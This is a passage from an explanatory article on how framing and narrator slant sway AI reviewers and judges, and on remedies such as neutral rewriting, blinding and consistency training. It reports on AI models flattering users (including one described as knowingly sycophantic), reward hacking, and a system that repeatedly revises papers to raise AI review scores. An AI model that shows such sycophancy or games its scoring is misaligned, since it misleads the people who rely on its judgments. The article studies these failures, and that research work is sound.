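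The effects varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 5 scored rewrites in both directions below the originals, by about 0.2 points on average, and marked the cautious ones down more. The effect also depended on which model did the rewriting. Emphasizing the evidence raised scores by about 0.44 points when Opus 4.8 rewrote the papers and 0.14 when GPT-5.5 did.

The effects also aren't additive. The six positive changes in the table sum to almost a full point, but papers with all six gained only 0.20 (0.38 with Opus 4.8 and 0.03 with GPT-5.5).

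### A strict reviewing prompt

Li and colleagues collected every review under two prompts, a standard one that resembled a normal conference form and a strict one. The strict prompt told the model to start from "reject", raise the score only for concrete evidence, and not reward "polished writing, confident framing, or strong claims" without technical support. If models followed framing only because nobody had told them not to, the strict prompt should have reduced the gaps between positive and negative versions.

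Strictness mostly lowered the scores. The average for the rewritten papers fell by 1.36 points, from 6.30 to 4.93, while their ranking stayed much the same. The gap between the positive and negative versions grew from 0.46 to 0.72 for evidence and from 0.47 to 0.61 for novelty, but barely changed for scope. Individual reviewers differed, and Li and colleagues conclude that strictness did not consistently strengthen or weaken the effect of framing.

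The larger gaps under the strict prompt may reflect a sensitivity to framing that was already there but hidden by high scores. Under the standard prompt, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite gave 104 of the 120 original papers a score of 8 or more, so good framing had little room to raise them. Under the strict prompt, it gave only 49 such scores, which left more room for framing to have a visible effect.

The strict prompt brought the scores closer to those of human reviewers, who had given these papers 4.78 on average. The five models' average scores for the original papers ranged from 5.20 to 7.72 under the standard prompt and from 4.27 to 6.46 under the strict one. A conference that checked only whether its AI reviewer was as severe as its human reviewers would probably have approved the strict prompt without learning that framing still affected the scores.

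### Low scores rising and high scores falling

Rewriting tended to raise the scores of papers that an AI reviewer had rated low and reduce the scores of those it had rated high. Under the standard prompt, emphasizing the evidence raised scores by an average of 1.05 points for papers that had started between 1 and 3, but reduced them by an average of 0.19 for papers that had started between 8 and 10. This could suggest that weak papers benefit most from good framing.

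Much of the pattern is probably regression to the mean. A score is partly luck, and most versions of a paper had only one review from each model under each prompt. A paper with an unluckily low score will usually score higher the next time, even if its text is unchanged. Li and colleagues accept that this may explain part of the pattern, as may the limits of the scale, since a paper near the top has more room to fall than to rise.

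Their own data support that explanation. GPT-5.5 gave 12 of the originals a score of 3 under the standard prompt. When GPT-5.5 also rewrote them, the versions with assertive novelty claims scored 0.58 points higher than these originals, and the cautious versions scored 0.50 points higher. If the assertive claims had caused the rise, the cautious versions' scores should not have risen as well.

The pattern also nearly disappears if we group the papers by their human ratings, which aren't affected by random variation in the AI reviewer's scores. For rewrites that combined all six positive changes, the average effect ran from +1.42 for the papers with the lowest AI scores to −0.88 for those with the highest. When the papers were grouped by human rating, it ran from +0.28 to +0.10, leaving out a top group of only three papers.

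Regression to the mean can't explain the gaps in the table above, because the positive and negative versions of a paper come from the same original and therefore have the same lucky or unlucky starting score.

### Confident wording and native-sounding English

*Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, October 2026) used more papers and made narrower changes. It covered 504 ICLR 2026 submissions, half of them accepted and half rejected. Claude Opus 5 wrote four versions of each, one with confident wording and one with hedges such as "may" and "suggests". The other two, both grammatical, imitated features that linguists associate with native and non-native English. Six AI reviewers then scored each version from 1 to 10, without seeing figures or appendices.

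The table shows the share of papers for which each version scored higher than its opposite. The remaining papers were ties.

| AI reviewer | Confident higher | Hedged higher | Native higher | Non-native higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 17% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 19% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 33% | 32% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52% | 9% | 24% | 19% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 36% | 10% | 19% | 17% |
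| GLM 4.7 | 55% | 19% | 37% | 34% |

All six reviewers favored the confident version by a statistically significant margin, and none significantly favored native or non-native English. The differences between the native and non-native versions were still detectable. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues told the reviewers to give weight to linguistic style, GPT-5.5 favored the native version 6.8 times as often as the non-native one, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 4.3 times as often. The result doesn't cover papers with grammatical errors.

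The last two columns of the table also serve as a rough control for ordinary variation in scores. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the native and non-native versions different scores for about 65% of papers, but the differences went almost equally in both directions. Its scores for an unchanged paper also had a standard deviation of 1.24 points between runs, compared with about 0.5 for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

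This instability can change acceptance decisions. With an acceptance threshold of 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted only the confident version for 21.0% of papers and only the hedged version for 2.8%. Its decision therefore flipped between versions for 23.8% of papers, with a net shift of 18.2 points towards the confident version. Gemini's flip rate was slightly higher, at 25.2%, but its net shift was only 5.0 points. Gemma and Qwen almost never changed a decision, because their average scores were so far above the threshold that they accepted nearly everything.

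#### A reward for confidence or a penalty for hedging?

The comparison between confident and hedged papers doesn't show which of the two moved the scores. For that we need the original papers, which the same reviewers also scored:

| AI reviewer | Original | Confident | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.55 | 3.62 | 3.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.68 | 4.58 | 4.17 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 5.29 | 4.74 | 4.52 |
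| Gemma 3 27B | 7.12 | 7.24 | 6.73 |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 8.02 | 8.02 | 7.71 |
| GLM 4.7 | 6.28 | 6.12 | 5.34 |

Every reviewer gave the hedged versions lower scores than the originals, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma gave the confident versions significantly higher ones. Claude and Gemini scored the originals above both rewrites. The originals contained 1.5 hedging expressions per 1,000 words, the confident versions 0.8 and the hedged versions 13.6. The confident versions therefore read much like the originals, while the hedged versions were unusually tentative. Most authors would probably lower their scores more by hedging heavily than they could raise them by sounding more confident.

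A further test with GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini supports the same conclusion. Adding hedges to the confident papers lowered the scores from all three. Removing the added words of certainty, such as "clearly", had a significant effect only with Claude. Adding such words to the hedged papers lowered the scores further, perhaps because a sentence that sounds both certain and tentative reads badly.

### Revising a paper in response to AI reviews

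In the June 2026 study by Yang and colleagues, a system showed a model the AI reviews of a paper, had it revise the presentation, collected new reviews and kept the revision if the reviews improved. It repeated this for up to eight rounds. The experimenters didn't choose the direction of each rewrite in advance, and the model couldn't change the experimental data, tables, figures, equations or proofs. The study's collection contained more than 500 recent preprints in machine learning, computer vision and language processing.

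The average score rose from 3.80 to 5.27 with Claude Sonnet 4 as the reviewer, from 4.18 to 5.42 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and from 5.12 to 6.03 with GPT-5 mini. The gain averaged 1.21 points out of 10 across the three models, and about 75% of papers gained at least one point. Changing how a paper interpreted and positioned its results raised scores more than polishing its prose or tables. This is consistent with the weak effect of vocabulary that Li and colleagues found.

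Yang and colleagues' gain is about six times the 0.20 points that Li and colleagues measured when they combined all six positive changes. On a subset of papers, Yang and colleagues also tried a single rewrite after one round of reviews. It gained 0.33 points with Sonnet 4 and 0.25 with Sonnet 4.5, which is closer to Li and colleagues' result, so most of the larger gain came from repeated revision.

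But Li and colleagues tried repeated rewriting and found that a third round added little, and that giving the rewriting model a review to work from was no better than a second rewrite without one. The two studies used different reviewers and papers. Li and colleagues also kept every version, while the system in the other study discarded revisions that did worse.

#### Did selection inflate the gain?

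Keeping the best of several versions favors those that got lucky reviews. The fair test is to send the chosen version to the same reviewer again and report only the new scores, but Yang and colleagues don't describe doing this.

Luck of this kind probably explains only a small part of the gain. The reviewers' scores for the same paper had a standard deviation of 0.10 to 0.28 points, and each round used the average of three reviews. If these averages differed only by random variation, choosing the best of eight would add roughly 0.1 to 0.2 points. Luck could have added more, because a harmless rewording may move a score more than a re-run does, and the system could have kept rewordings that happened to help.

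Reviews from models that played no part in selecting the revisions offer a better check. On a smaller set of papers, the revisions gained 1.42 points with the reviewer that had guided them and 0.88 points, more than half as much, with the other two models. Gains with those two models ranged from 0.13 to 1.93 points. Some of the difference may be because the selected versions had scored well by chance, and some may be because the revisions suited the reviewer that guided them.

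### Why stressing strengths worked better than answering criticism

One paper in the study proposed a measure of how well a method simplifies complex data, and tested it on two datasets. Claude Sonnet 4.5 first gave the paper 3 out of 10 and wrote that it "addresses a genuine gap". After a revision that added no experiments, Claude gave it 6 and called the work "the first" to address a "fundamental gap". The revised paper described its two datasets as "complementary data regimes", and Claude repeated that phrase as praise in its review.

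The model here adopted the narrator's description of the work. One selected case can't show how often this happens, but it shows how a paper's claims about its own merits can end up in a review as if they were the reviewer's findings.

The revisions softened reviewers' criticism less often than they increased praise. Yang and colleagues had another model compare the reviews of each revision with those of the original paper. The reviews of the revision described the strengths more favorably in 86.1% of rounds. They criticized the weaknesses less severely in 68.4% of rounds and more severely in the other 31.6%. In 18.4% of rounds, both the praise and the criticism grew stronger.

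A likely reason is that the evidence never changed. A reviewer can praise a contribution more warmly without any new results, but the complaint that two datasets are too few remains true until the authors test a third. Explaining why there are only two may also draw attention to the problem. In the example, the complaint about the datasets became milder but remained, even though the same datasets now appeared among the strengths. For papers with concrete gaps in their experiments, scores leveled off at about 5.0 to 5.5, so the reviewers still gave the evidence some weight.

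The system's rules probably exaggerate the contrast. It kept a revision only if the strengths had clearly improved, but it allowed slightly harsher criticism. Each round started from the best version so far, but its revisions were still compared with the original. Later rounds therefore began with strengths that already looked better, though the weaknesses might not have improved.

### Did the rewrites change the science?

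The conclusions of all three studies depend on the rewrites changing the framing without changing the science. Li and colleagues relied on instructions to the rewriting models and on automatic checks that citations, equations, code and similar elements had survived. Those checks can't detect whether a rewritten sentence claims more than the original.

Macharla Vasu and colleagues compared the meaning of short passages and found similarity scores of at least 0.997 out of 1, but such a score may barely change when one word in an important claim is altered. A stricter measure of factual consistency gave 0.965 for the confident versions and 0.895 for the hedged ones. Their illustration of the method, which uses their own paper, includes such an alteration. The original says that a rewrite "should preserve the scientific content" of a paper, while the confident version says that it "preserves"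 that content. This turns a requirement into a statement of fact, and a careful reviewer might well respond to the difference.

Only Yang and colleagues had people compare the versions. Three annotators read 30 pairs without knowing which version was the original, and rated from 0 to 2 how well five elements matched. The averages were 1.93 for the experimental setup, 1.87 for the method, 1.63 for the core contribution, 1.60 for the results and 0.97 for the conclusions and main claims. Only 20 of the 30 pairs met the study's threshold for preserved content.

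The 1.21 points measure the combined effect of a new presentation and some changed claims. On average, the annotators found the papers' main claims only partly preserved, and those claims are part of what a reviewer has to judge. Yang and colleagues conclude that the science stayed the same, because the low ratings concern the narrative, but that is too generous.

#### Bolder claims and clearer writing

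If a paper's claims change, some changes in its scores are justified but others are not. A paper that claims less makes a smaller contribution, so a reviewer can reasonably mark it down. This may explain the effect of scope, since the narrower versions lost points mainly for contribution. If a paper claims more on the same evidence, its claims are harder to support, so its soundness rating should stay the same or fall.

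The AI reviewers often did the reverse. In Li and colleagues' test with the strict prompt, the soundness rating of papers that initially scored 6 or 7 rose by 0.25 on a scale from 1 to 4 when the rewrite emphasized the evidence, and fell by 0.10 when it played the evidence down. Confident wording also raised the soundness and evidence ratings from all six reviewers that Macharla Vasu and colleagues tested.

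The confident versions may also have been better written. A paper that states plainly which method beat which rival is easier to assess, and the reviewers' instructions allowed credit for clarity. But in the group that started with a 6 or 7, the presentation rating moved by only +0.04 and −0.02, much less than the soundness rating. In the study of confident wording, GPT-5.5, Claude and GLM rated the confident papers as clearer, so clarity may explain part of their preference. Gemma and Qwen showed no significant difference in their clarity ratings but still favored the confident version several times as often as the hedged one.

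A model reviewing a paper could also treat hedging as evidence, as models do with an author's name, because researchers who hedge a lot may know of problems they haven't described. But hedges, like an alarming headline, should add little evidence once the model has the full text.

### Comparison with human reviewers

None of the three studies gave the rewritten papers to human reviewers, so we don't know whether people would have done better. Spin in medical abstracts shifted older models' ratings much more than clinicians' ratings, but rating a treatment from an abstract is a different task from reviewing a full paper.

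Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which Politzer-Ahles and colleagues found preliminary signs that human reviewers rate the same scientific content lower when the abstract is in non-native-like English. The AI reviewers showed no significant preference of that kind in their overall scores, so they may be fairer than people in this respect. The comparison is loose because the AI reviewers read whole papers and the two studies used different rewrites. Macharla Vasu and colleagues also cite Sayegh and colleagues (2024), who found a modest association between writing style and recommendations in a simulated peer review.

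Human reviewers' scores also differ from one another by more than most of these framing effects. In the 504 papers, a reviewer's score differed from the average of the other reviewers' scores for the same paper by about 1.5 points out of 10, while the largest gap in the table from Li and colleagues is 0.59 points. But disagreements between people partly cancel out when a conference averages several reviews. If every AI reviewer on a panel marked down cautious authors, averaging their scores would not remove the bias.

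An AI reviewer can agree closely with human scores and still be swayed by an author's framing. Macharla Vasu and colleagues compared three AI reviewers with people, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores were the closest to the human average, closer than a typical human reviewer's. But it also favored confident papers over hedged ones by seven to one, the highest ratio of the six models.

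## Whether neutral re-framing and other remedies work

Telling AI reviewers to be strict lowered their scores but did not reliably stop confident wording from helping an author. A user could instead give a more specific instruction that names the slant and tells the model to ignore it. Beyond instructions, users and developers can rewrite the document, compare the model's verdicts on several versions, or retrain the model.

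### Warnings in the prompt

Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, tested a plain warning on contested yes/no questions, such as whether video games make children smarter. The user added a hint after each question, which pointed to yes in one version ("It is certainly the case") and to no in the other ("It is certainly not the case"). Neither hint gave a reason. The effect of the hints was scored as:

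S = log₁₀(share of yes answers when the hint says yes / share of yes answers when the hint says no)

A model that answered yes to 60% of the questions with the first hint and 30% with the second would score log₁₀ 2, or 0.30. A score of zero means the hint made no difference, and a negative score means the model tended to answer against it.

The warning told the model not to be sycophantic and added, "Do not let the user's premise influence your final answer." It only partly reduced the effect in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and increased it in Llama 4 Scout. Claude Haiku 4.5 overcorrected and became more likely to disagree with the user. The warning helped least when the user sounded certain.

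Christian and Mazor found a similar result in their 60 disputes. When they told GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic, the "my side" label shifted its verdicts 5.94 logits against the user, instead of 9.34 towards them. If Haas herself asked who was at fault, this instruction could replace a bias in her favor with a bias against her. Qwen2.5-7B still leaned towards the user by more than 11 logits under every instruction they tried.

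Bhalla and Gligorić's alternative makes the model work through five steps:

1. Identify what the user's hint suggests and give a first answer.
2. Say what the answer would be if the hint pointed the other way.
3. Decide which side general knowledge supports.
4. Answer as if the user had given no hint.
5. Give a final answer.

The prompt includes ten worked examples. Llama 4 Scout, given this prompt, scored 0.07 when the user sounded fairly sure and 0.06 when the user sounded certain, so it answered yes only about 1.2 times as often when the hint was yes. The method also worked for most models on Reddit quarrels, although all the examples came from debate questions.

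The examples may contribute to this effect by teaching the model to disagree. In all ten, the first answer contradicts the user's hint, although the final answer agrees with the user in five and disagrees in the other five. That could explain why Claude Haiku 4.5 overcorrected. When the user sounded fairly sure, its score averaged about zero without any remedy and −0.24 with the five steps. With the steps, it answered yes only 57% as often when the user hinted at yes as when the user hinted at no.

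Bhalla and Gligorić also checked, on Claude Sonnet 4.6 only, whether the five steps made the model ignore real evidence. They gave it 100 questions with added evidence for or against the claim, and it still responded to that evidence. The check matters because the warnings in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* made models discount credible sources as well as users.

More specific instructions have done better than a bare warning on newer models. *FIGS* (2026) used a system prompt that asked for appropriate warmth and gave rules for holding a position under pressure and drawing proportionate conclusions. In multi-turn conversations, sycophancy fell from 27.4% to 8.2% in GPT-6 Astra and from 64.4% to 24.9% in Gemini 3.8 Flash. A colder, facts-only prompt reduced Gemini's rate by another 17.5 points but raised its failure rate on a test of appropriate emotional support by 40.9 points.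 The rules seem to match the behavior the benchmark measures, so the gains could be smaller elsewhere.

All these prompts target pressure from the user. The clerk isn't pressing for any verdict, so a warning about the user's premise wouldn't address the problem in Haas's report. The closest evidence on slanted documents comes from the medical abstracts, where asking models to look for spin before rating a treatment reduced the spin's effect but didn't remove it.

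Turning a user's statements into questions may reduce sycophancy more than explicit instructions do. For example, "Pruitt was at fault" would become "Was Pruitt at fault?" *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes earlier research that found this effect.

### Rewriting the document first

Neutral re-framing applies the same idea to the whole input. Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023), in *System 2 Attention (Is Something You Might Need Too)*, proposed an early version, named after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's term for slow, deliberate thinking. It has two steps:

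1. The model receives the full input and an instruction to "extract the part that is unbiased and not their opinion". It writes out the remaining context and the question separately.
2. The model answers from this rewrite alone, with an added instruction to answer in an unbiased way. It no longer sees the original.

Suppose Haas sends the clerk a second report:

> Pruitt carelessly left the freezer door open for 50 minutes, and we lost 300 kg of fish. He looked unwell that afternoon. I think he knew I had muted the door alarm, but I'm not certain. I should have checked on him, though he is frankly the worst loader I've ever had.

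The first step might produce this:

> Context: The freezer door was open for 50 minutes, and 300 kg of fish was lost. The door alarm had been muted.
>
> Question: Who was mainly responsible for the loss?

The rewrite rightly drops "carelessly" and "the worst loader I've ever had", but it also drops who left the door open and who muted the alarm, so the model can't answer the question. It omits Pruitt's apparent illness, perhaps because "looked unwell" sounds like an impression, and Haas's belief that he knew about the alarm, which is uncertain but relevant. The most serious loss is "I should have checked on him", an opinion that is also an admission and therefore some of the best evidence in the report.

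Weston and Sukhbaatar tested the method on LLaMA-2-70B-chat, a model from 2023, using 200 factual questions to which the user had added a tentative opinion. The accuracy was:

| What the model saw when answering | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Question with the user's opinion | 62.8% |
| Same, with an instruction to answer in an unbiased way | 71.7% |
| Rewrite and original together | 74.5% |
| Rewrite alone | 80.3% |
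| Question that never had an opinion | 82.0% |

The rewrite recovered nearly all the lost accuracy, but only when the model couldn't see the original. It also removed good advice. When the user suggested the right answer, the model was right 92% of the time with only the added instruction, but with the rewrite it was no more accurate than if the user had said nothing.

A second test is closer to the clerk's problem, because the text contained slant of its own. The model commented on a quoted argument after the user said whether they liked it or had written it. GPT-4 scored the objectivity of the comments at 2.23 out of 5 with the user's remark, 3.0 without it, and 3.82 after the rewrite. The rewrite scored higher than deleting the remark, probably because it also toned down the argument. However, the score was 5 minus the strength of the comment's positive or negative tone, so a harsh comment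 on a bad argument would count as less objective than a bland one.

Christian and Mazor later confirmed that the original must be removed from the conversation. They gave GPT-4.1 yes/no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, then inserted a correct rewrite without the person's race or gender into the same conversation and told the model to consider only the rewrite. Its answers no longer detectably favored any group, but they differed by an average of 7.25 logits from those of a copy that was never given the original, compared with 3.85 when no remedy was used. The unusual conversation may have changed some answers by itself, but a fresh session with only the rewrite would avoid both that effect and the original's influence.

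### A neutral rewrite is also a framing

The main objection to re-framing is that a model has to decide what counts as slant. "Pruitt left the door open" is a plain fact if he was the last to use the door, but an accusation if someone else came through after him. The rewriting model has to determine who used the door last before it can classify the sentence as neutral, and that is part of what the clerk wants to find out.

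Newer prompts leave the same decision to the model. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) includes one that tells a model to remove "emotionally loaded framing" and "leading language" but keep everything relevant to the task. In a bullying complaint, the emotional language may be relevant, because the harm is partly what the writer felt.

Park and colleagues found that models also tend to play down who was responsible when they try to sound neutral. The invented rewrite above does this for both Pruitt and Haas.

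Re-framing can still make the process fairer. If one model rewrites both Haas's report and Pruitt's, it applies the same habits to both, and neither gains much from having written to the clerk. But those habits can favor one role in a dispute over another. A rewriter that tends to leave out who did what will help the person who left the door open, whoever tells the story, and will help the person in the same position in every other dispute the clerk handles. Comparing the two narrators' versions would not reveal this bias, because both would contain it.

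To test whether the verdict depends on which model does the rewriting, three models could each rewrite Haas's report, and a fourth could judge each rewrite in a separate session. If the verdict did depend on the rewriter, the clerk would only have exchanged one narrator for another. This could well happen, since van Nuenen and Sachdeva's third-person retellings, which were also meant to use neutral language, changed 27.3% of verdicts. Those quarrels had no correct verdict, so it is unclear whether the changes were improvements.

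The rewriter could also attribute judgments instead of deleting them:

> Haas says Pruitt left the freezer door open for 50 minutes and looked unwell. She says she had muted the door alarm and thinks he knew, but is not certain. She says she should have checked on him.

This version keeps the admission and the doubt, and it shows whose account it is. It is still selective because it leaves out Haas's low opinion of Pruitt's work, which might be prejudice or might come from years of watching him load pallets.

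### Comparing verdicts across versions

The clerk could ask the model for a verdict on several versions of the document and see whether it stays the same. Reordering is the safest change because it keeps the same sentences. Hiding who wrote what is nearly as safe if it only requires changing a label. Swapping the narrator is riskier because a model that retells Haas's report from Pruitt's side has to guess what Pruitt would say. If Pruitt wrote his own report, the clerk should use that instead.

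Christian and Mazor hid the user's identity by replacing "my side" and "their side" with random labels such as "Person D's side" and "Person Q's side". A fresh copy of the model saw only these labels, so it couldn't favor the user. They then showed the copy's blinded answer to the model that knew who the user was and let that model decide. GPT-4.1 followed the blinded answer 83% of the time when that answer favored the user and 76% when it didn't, so a smaller bias towards the user remained. Christian and Mazor conclude that the model was sometimes knowingly sycophantic. The clerk can avoid the problem by using the blinded answer directly.

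The models didn't blind themselves reliably. They rarely consulted a blinded copy when judging disputes, and when they did, they often left out information it needed. In the decisions about loans and jobs, GPT-4.1 left gendered pronouns in 33% of the prompts it wrote for its copy after being told to ignore race and gender. Blinding also doesn't change the wording of the two accounts, so Person D's report still contains the word "carelessly".

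Asking the narrator for more detail doesn't replace a second version. *Sweet Talkers* (2026) compared relationship advice given from each partner's perspective. Follow-up questions made models less likely to simply validate the user, but they could widen the difference between the two perspectives and bring the model closer to the user's moral stance.

#### DeFrame

A model can also make the comparison itself before it gives its final answer. In Lim, Kim and Whang's *DeFrame* (2026), the model answers a question and then rewrites the question with the opposite framing. It uses both versions to write a short guideline for answering them consistently, then revises its first answer. For the clerk, "Was Pruitt at fault?" might become "Was Pruitt blameless?", and the guideline might be to apply the same standard of care to both. This takes four calls to the model instead of one.

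Lim and colleagues designed DeFrame for social stereotypes, such as "men are more rational than women" and its counterpart "women are more emotional than men". They tested eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. On one benchmark of short scenarios, DeFrame reduced the average gap in bias between positively and negatively framed questions by 92%, and overall bias by 93%. Several simpler prompts reduced bias but left much of the gap.

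The scenarios in this test deliberately left out the information needed to answer, so the right answer was always "unknown". A model that said "unknown" more often would have improved on both measures. The result therefore doesn't show whether DeFrame would help a model reach the right verdict when a report contains enough evidence.

The opposite framing also sometimes contributed less than the remedy's name suggests. With Llama-3.1-8B on a benchmark of harmful requests, the gap between framings was 3.1 percentage points without any remedy. Asking the model to revise its answer reduced the gap to 2.4, adding a guideline reduced it to 1.9, and adding the opposite framing reduced it to 1.7. For questions about disability in the first benchmark, however, Lim and colleagues nearly eliminated the gap only after adding the opposite framing.

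#### Refusing to decide when the verdict changes

DeFrame always returns an answer. A stricter rule would accept a verdict only if it were the same in every version and send the other cases to a person. Suppose the clerk has 200 disputes, each with a report from both parties, and an investigator later establishes who was at fault. A model judges each dispute twice, once from each report. These invented figures show what might happen:

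| Outcome of the comparison | Disputes | First verdict correct |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict from both reports | 150 | 117 (78%) |
| Different verdicts | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| All disputes | 200 | 140 (70%) |

The clerk needs 400 verdicts instead of 200. The accepted verdicts are right 78% of the time instead of 70%, but the clerk has to settle a quarter of the disputes in some other way. If the second party hadn't sent a report, a model would have to write one, bringing the total to 600 calls. DeFrame would take 800 calls and decide every dispute.

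Adding more checks would leave more cases undecided. If swapping the narrator, hiding the names and reordering the facts each changed 15% of verdicts independently, only 0.85³, or 61%, would stay the same under all three. The real share would probably be higher because the same close cases tend to change under each check. Some of those verdicts would also change if the model simply read the original report again, so the clerk could save money by running that test first and setting aside any case where the verdict varies.

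The 33 wrong verdicts that stayed the same in both versions are a bigger problem, because the comparison makes them look trustworthy. If neither Haas nor Pruitt mentioned that a third person had used the freezer, every version would lack that fact, and the model could give the same wrong verdict each time.

### Keeping the viewpoints apart in a summary

Sometimes the clerk needs a fair account of the dispute rather than a verdict. *MoDS*, a system by Balepur, Siu and colleagues (2025), stops one document from dominating a summary by having a model read each document separately. It works like a panel discussion:

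1. One model chooses the topics for the summary.
2. A moderator model picks the documents relevant to each topic and writes a question suited to each document.
3. For each chosen document, a separate "speaker" finds the three most relevant passages and lists the points they make on each side.
4. The system records these points in an outline, with their sources, and writes the summary from it.

In the fish example, one speaker would handle Haas's report, another Pruitt's and a third the alarm log, so Haas couldn't crowd out the others by writing ten pages.

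Balepur and colleagues used GPT-4 to summarize 473 sets of about ten documents each on questions such as whether law school is worth it. On one of their two collections, three-topic summaries cited 87% of the documents when GPT-4 read each document separately, compared with 59% when it read them all in a single prompt. When the same method was changed to use one prompt for all the documents, the share of documents in its outline fell from 78% to 46%.

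In a study, 76 participants also rated individual paragraphs from that collection as more balanced for MoDS than for the single prompt, with averages of 3.84 and 2.78 out of 5. Readability was slightly lower for MoDS, at 4.21 compared with 4.44. The system also needs many more calls, and because each speaker uses only three passages at a time, it could miss an important detail elsewhere in the document.

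One of the measures of balance rewards citing equal numbers of documents from each side. This suits the questions Balepur and colleagues chose, because they assumed that both answers were equally valid. It would be less suitable for the depot example if nine workers confirmed that the door was open and one denied it.

*The Rashomon Wikipedia* (Creanga, Dinu and Dinu, 2026) tested a simpler approach on accounts of Vlad the Impaler's night attack on an Ottoman camp in 1462. The Romanian and Turkish Wikipedia articles differ on points such as whether the attack succeeded. Creanga and colleagues extracted conflicting claims from the two articles and gave a model four prompts for combining them into a summary. Another model rated each summary's neutrality from 0 to 1.

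Asking the model simply to summarize the sources scored 0.47, because it often adopted one side's version. Telling it to attribute each claim and leave the dispute unresolved scored 1.00. Creanga and colleagues defined neutrality as representing the conflict and attributing the claims without endorsing either side. The prompt nearly restated this definition, which makes the perfect score less impressive. Asking the model to write as a peer-reviewed historian scored 0.97, so a much less specific instruction also worked. The test covered one event, and no human readers rated the summaries.

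Careful attribution can't correct a biased choice of sources. Creanga and colleagues examined 119 citations in the Romanian, Hungarian and English articles on a different battle, fought in 1330, and found only two sources that appeared in more than one article. In the Romanian article, 91% of citations supported the Romanian side. Removing every loaded word from that article would still leave readers with one nation's account.

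Attribution can also make weak claims seem more credible than they are. If one source reports 15,000 casualties and another reports 1,500, a summary should give both figures instead of averaging them, and note if one is badly supported. Creanga and colleagues warn that keeping every viewpoint can create false balance. In the clerk's case, "Haas says the alarm was on, but the log records it as muted" is properly attributed, but it omits that the log is much better evidence.

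### Training models to give consistent answers

The remedies so far have to be repeated for every document. *Consistency training* tries to build the same resistance into the model. *Position* (2026) expresses the goal as:

f(g(x)) = f(x)

Here x is a prompt, g makes a change that shouldn't matter, and f is the model's answer. If g adds "I believe the answer is B" to a question, the answer should stay the same. The formula works only if the change is irrelevant. To apply it to Haas's report, someone would have to decide which changes are irrelevant, and a neutral rewriter has the same difficulty.

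Irpan, Turner and Kurzeja (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, trained Gemini 2.5 Flash in two ways. The first trained the model to answer a prompt with an added cue as it had answered the same prompt without the cue. The second made the model's internal activity similar for both prompts. The two methods reduced sycophancy equally well.

But ignoring a cue isn't always right. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) compared these two methods with two newer ones on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They trained the models on multiple-choice questions that included a suggested answer, then tested them with both wrong and correct suggestions.

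All four methods made the models follow wrong suggestions less often, and the strongest removed nearly all of the effect in Llama. But correct suggestions lost about as much influence. Before training, on questions the models got wrong by themselves, they followed either kind of suggestion more than half the time. The drop for correct suggestions was between 2 percentage points smaller and 7 points larger than the drop for wrong ones. A model trained this way might be less swayed by Haas's unsupported claims, but also by her correct ones.

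The training data partly explain this. About 80% of the suggestions in training were wrong, so ignoring them all was a good strategy. In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026), the user's added statement in the sycophancy data always promotes a wrong answer. Gupta and colleagues adjusted one method's training answers to reflect whether the suggestion was correct, but this mostly weakened the whole effect. They point to a more promising approach by Qian Wang and colleagues, who made the suggestions right half the time and rewarded correct answers. The models trained this way still performed well when the suggestion was right.

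The resistance also depended on where the suggestion appeared. Gupta and colleagues always put it before the question in training. When they tested it at the end of the prompt, two of the methods removed less than a tenth of its effect, and another made Llama more susceptible than it was before training. Training with suggestions in several positions helped when the suggestion came at the end, but in Llama it halved the benefit when the suggestion came at the beginning. A narrator's slant runs through a whole document and rarely takes the form of a suggested answer, so there is little reason to expect this training to protect a model from it. The study also tested only two small models, which answered with a single letter.

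Consistency training can make a model worse if it is already consistently wrong. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) found that the training reliably reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, but increased sycophancy. Africa and Mani attribute the increase to their use of models that were already sycophantic, whose sycophantic answers varied little and so were reinforced by training for consistency. A model that always agrees with the narrator would pass a consistency test as long as the narrator stayed the same.

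#### Training for political balance

Comparing a model's answers about opposing sides avoids that problem. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave models matching requests about opposing subjects, such as Obama and Reagan or socialism and capitalism, and compared the rhetoric of the answers. In one example, GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity but declined to make a "blanket attack" on Islam. These tests examine what a model writes on request rather than how it reads a slanted document, but the training method could extend to pairs of opposing narrators.

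Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B with about 1,000 prompts. Its score for treating the two sides alike rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, and its score for answering helpfully rose from 51.6% to 95.1%. GPT-5.5 scored 38.0% and 76.3% on the same two measures. The comparison favors the trained model, because its training rewarded it for avoiding the same list of rhetorical techniques that the test measured.

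Rewarding balance alone would have pushed the model to hedge or refuse every request equally. Phan and colleagues prevented this by multiplying the balance score by a helpfulness score, so an empty answer earned no reward. Training on pairs of narrators would need a similar safeguard, or the model could learn to always say that both parties were partly at fault.

The method also relies on a model to set the midpoint. For each training topic, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote one left-leaning answer and one right-leaning answer, and the trained model received the highest reward for answers halfway between them. If the left-leaning answer was mild and the right-leaning one extreme, the midpoint would lean right. In a dispute over facts, the midpoint may also be false. If Haas said that Pruitt left the door open for 50 minutes, Pruitt said 10 and the door sensor recorded 50, a model trained to aim for the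 middle would be wrong to answer 30.
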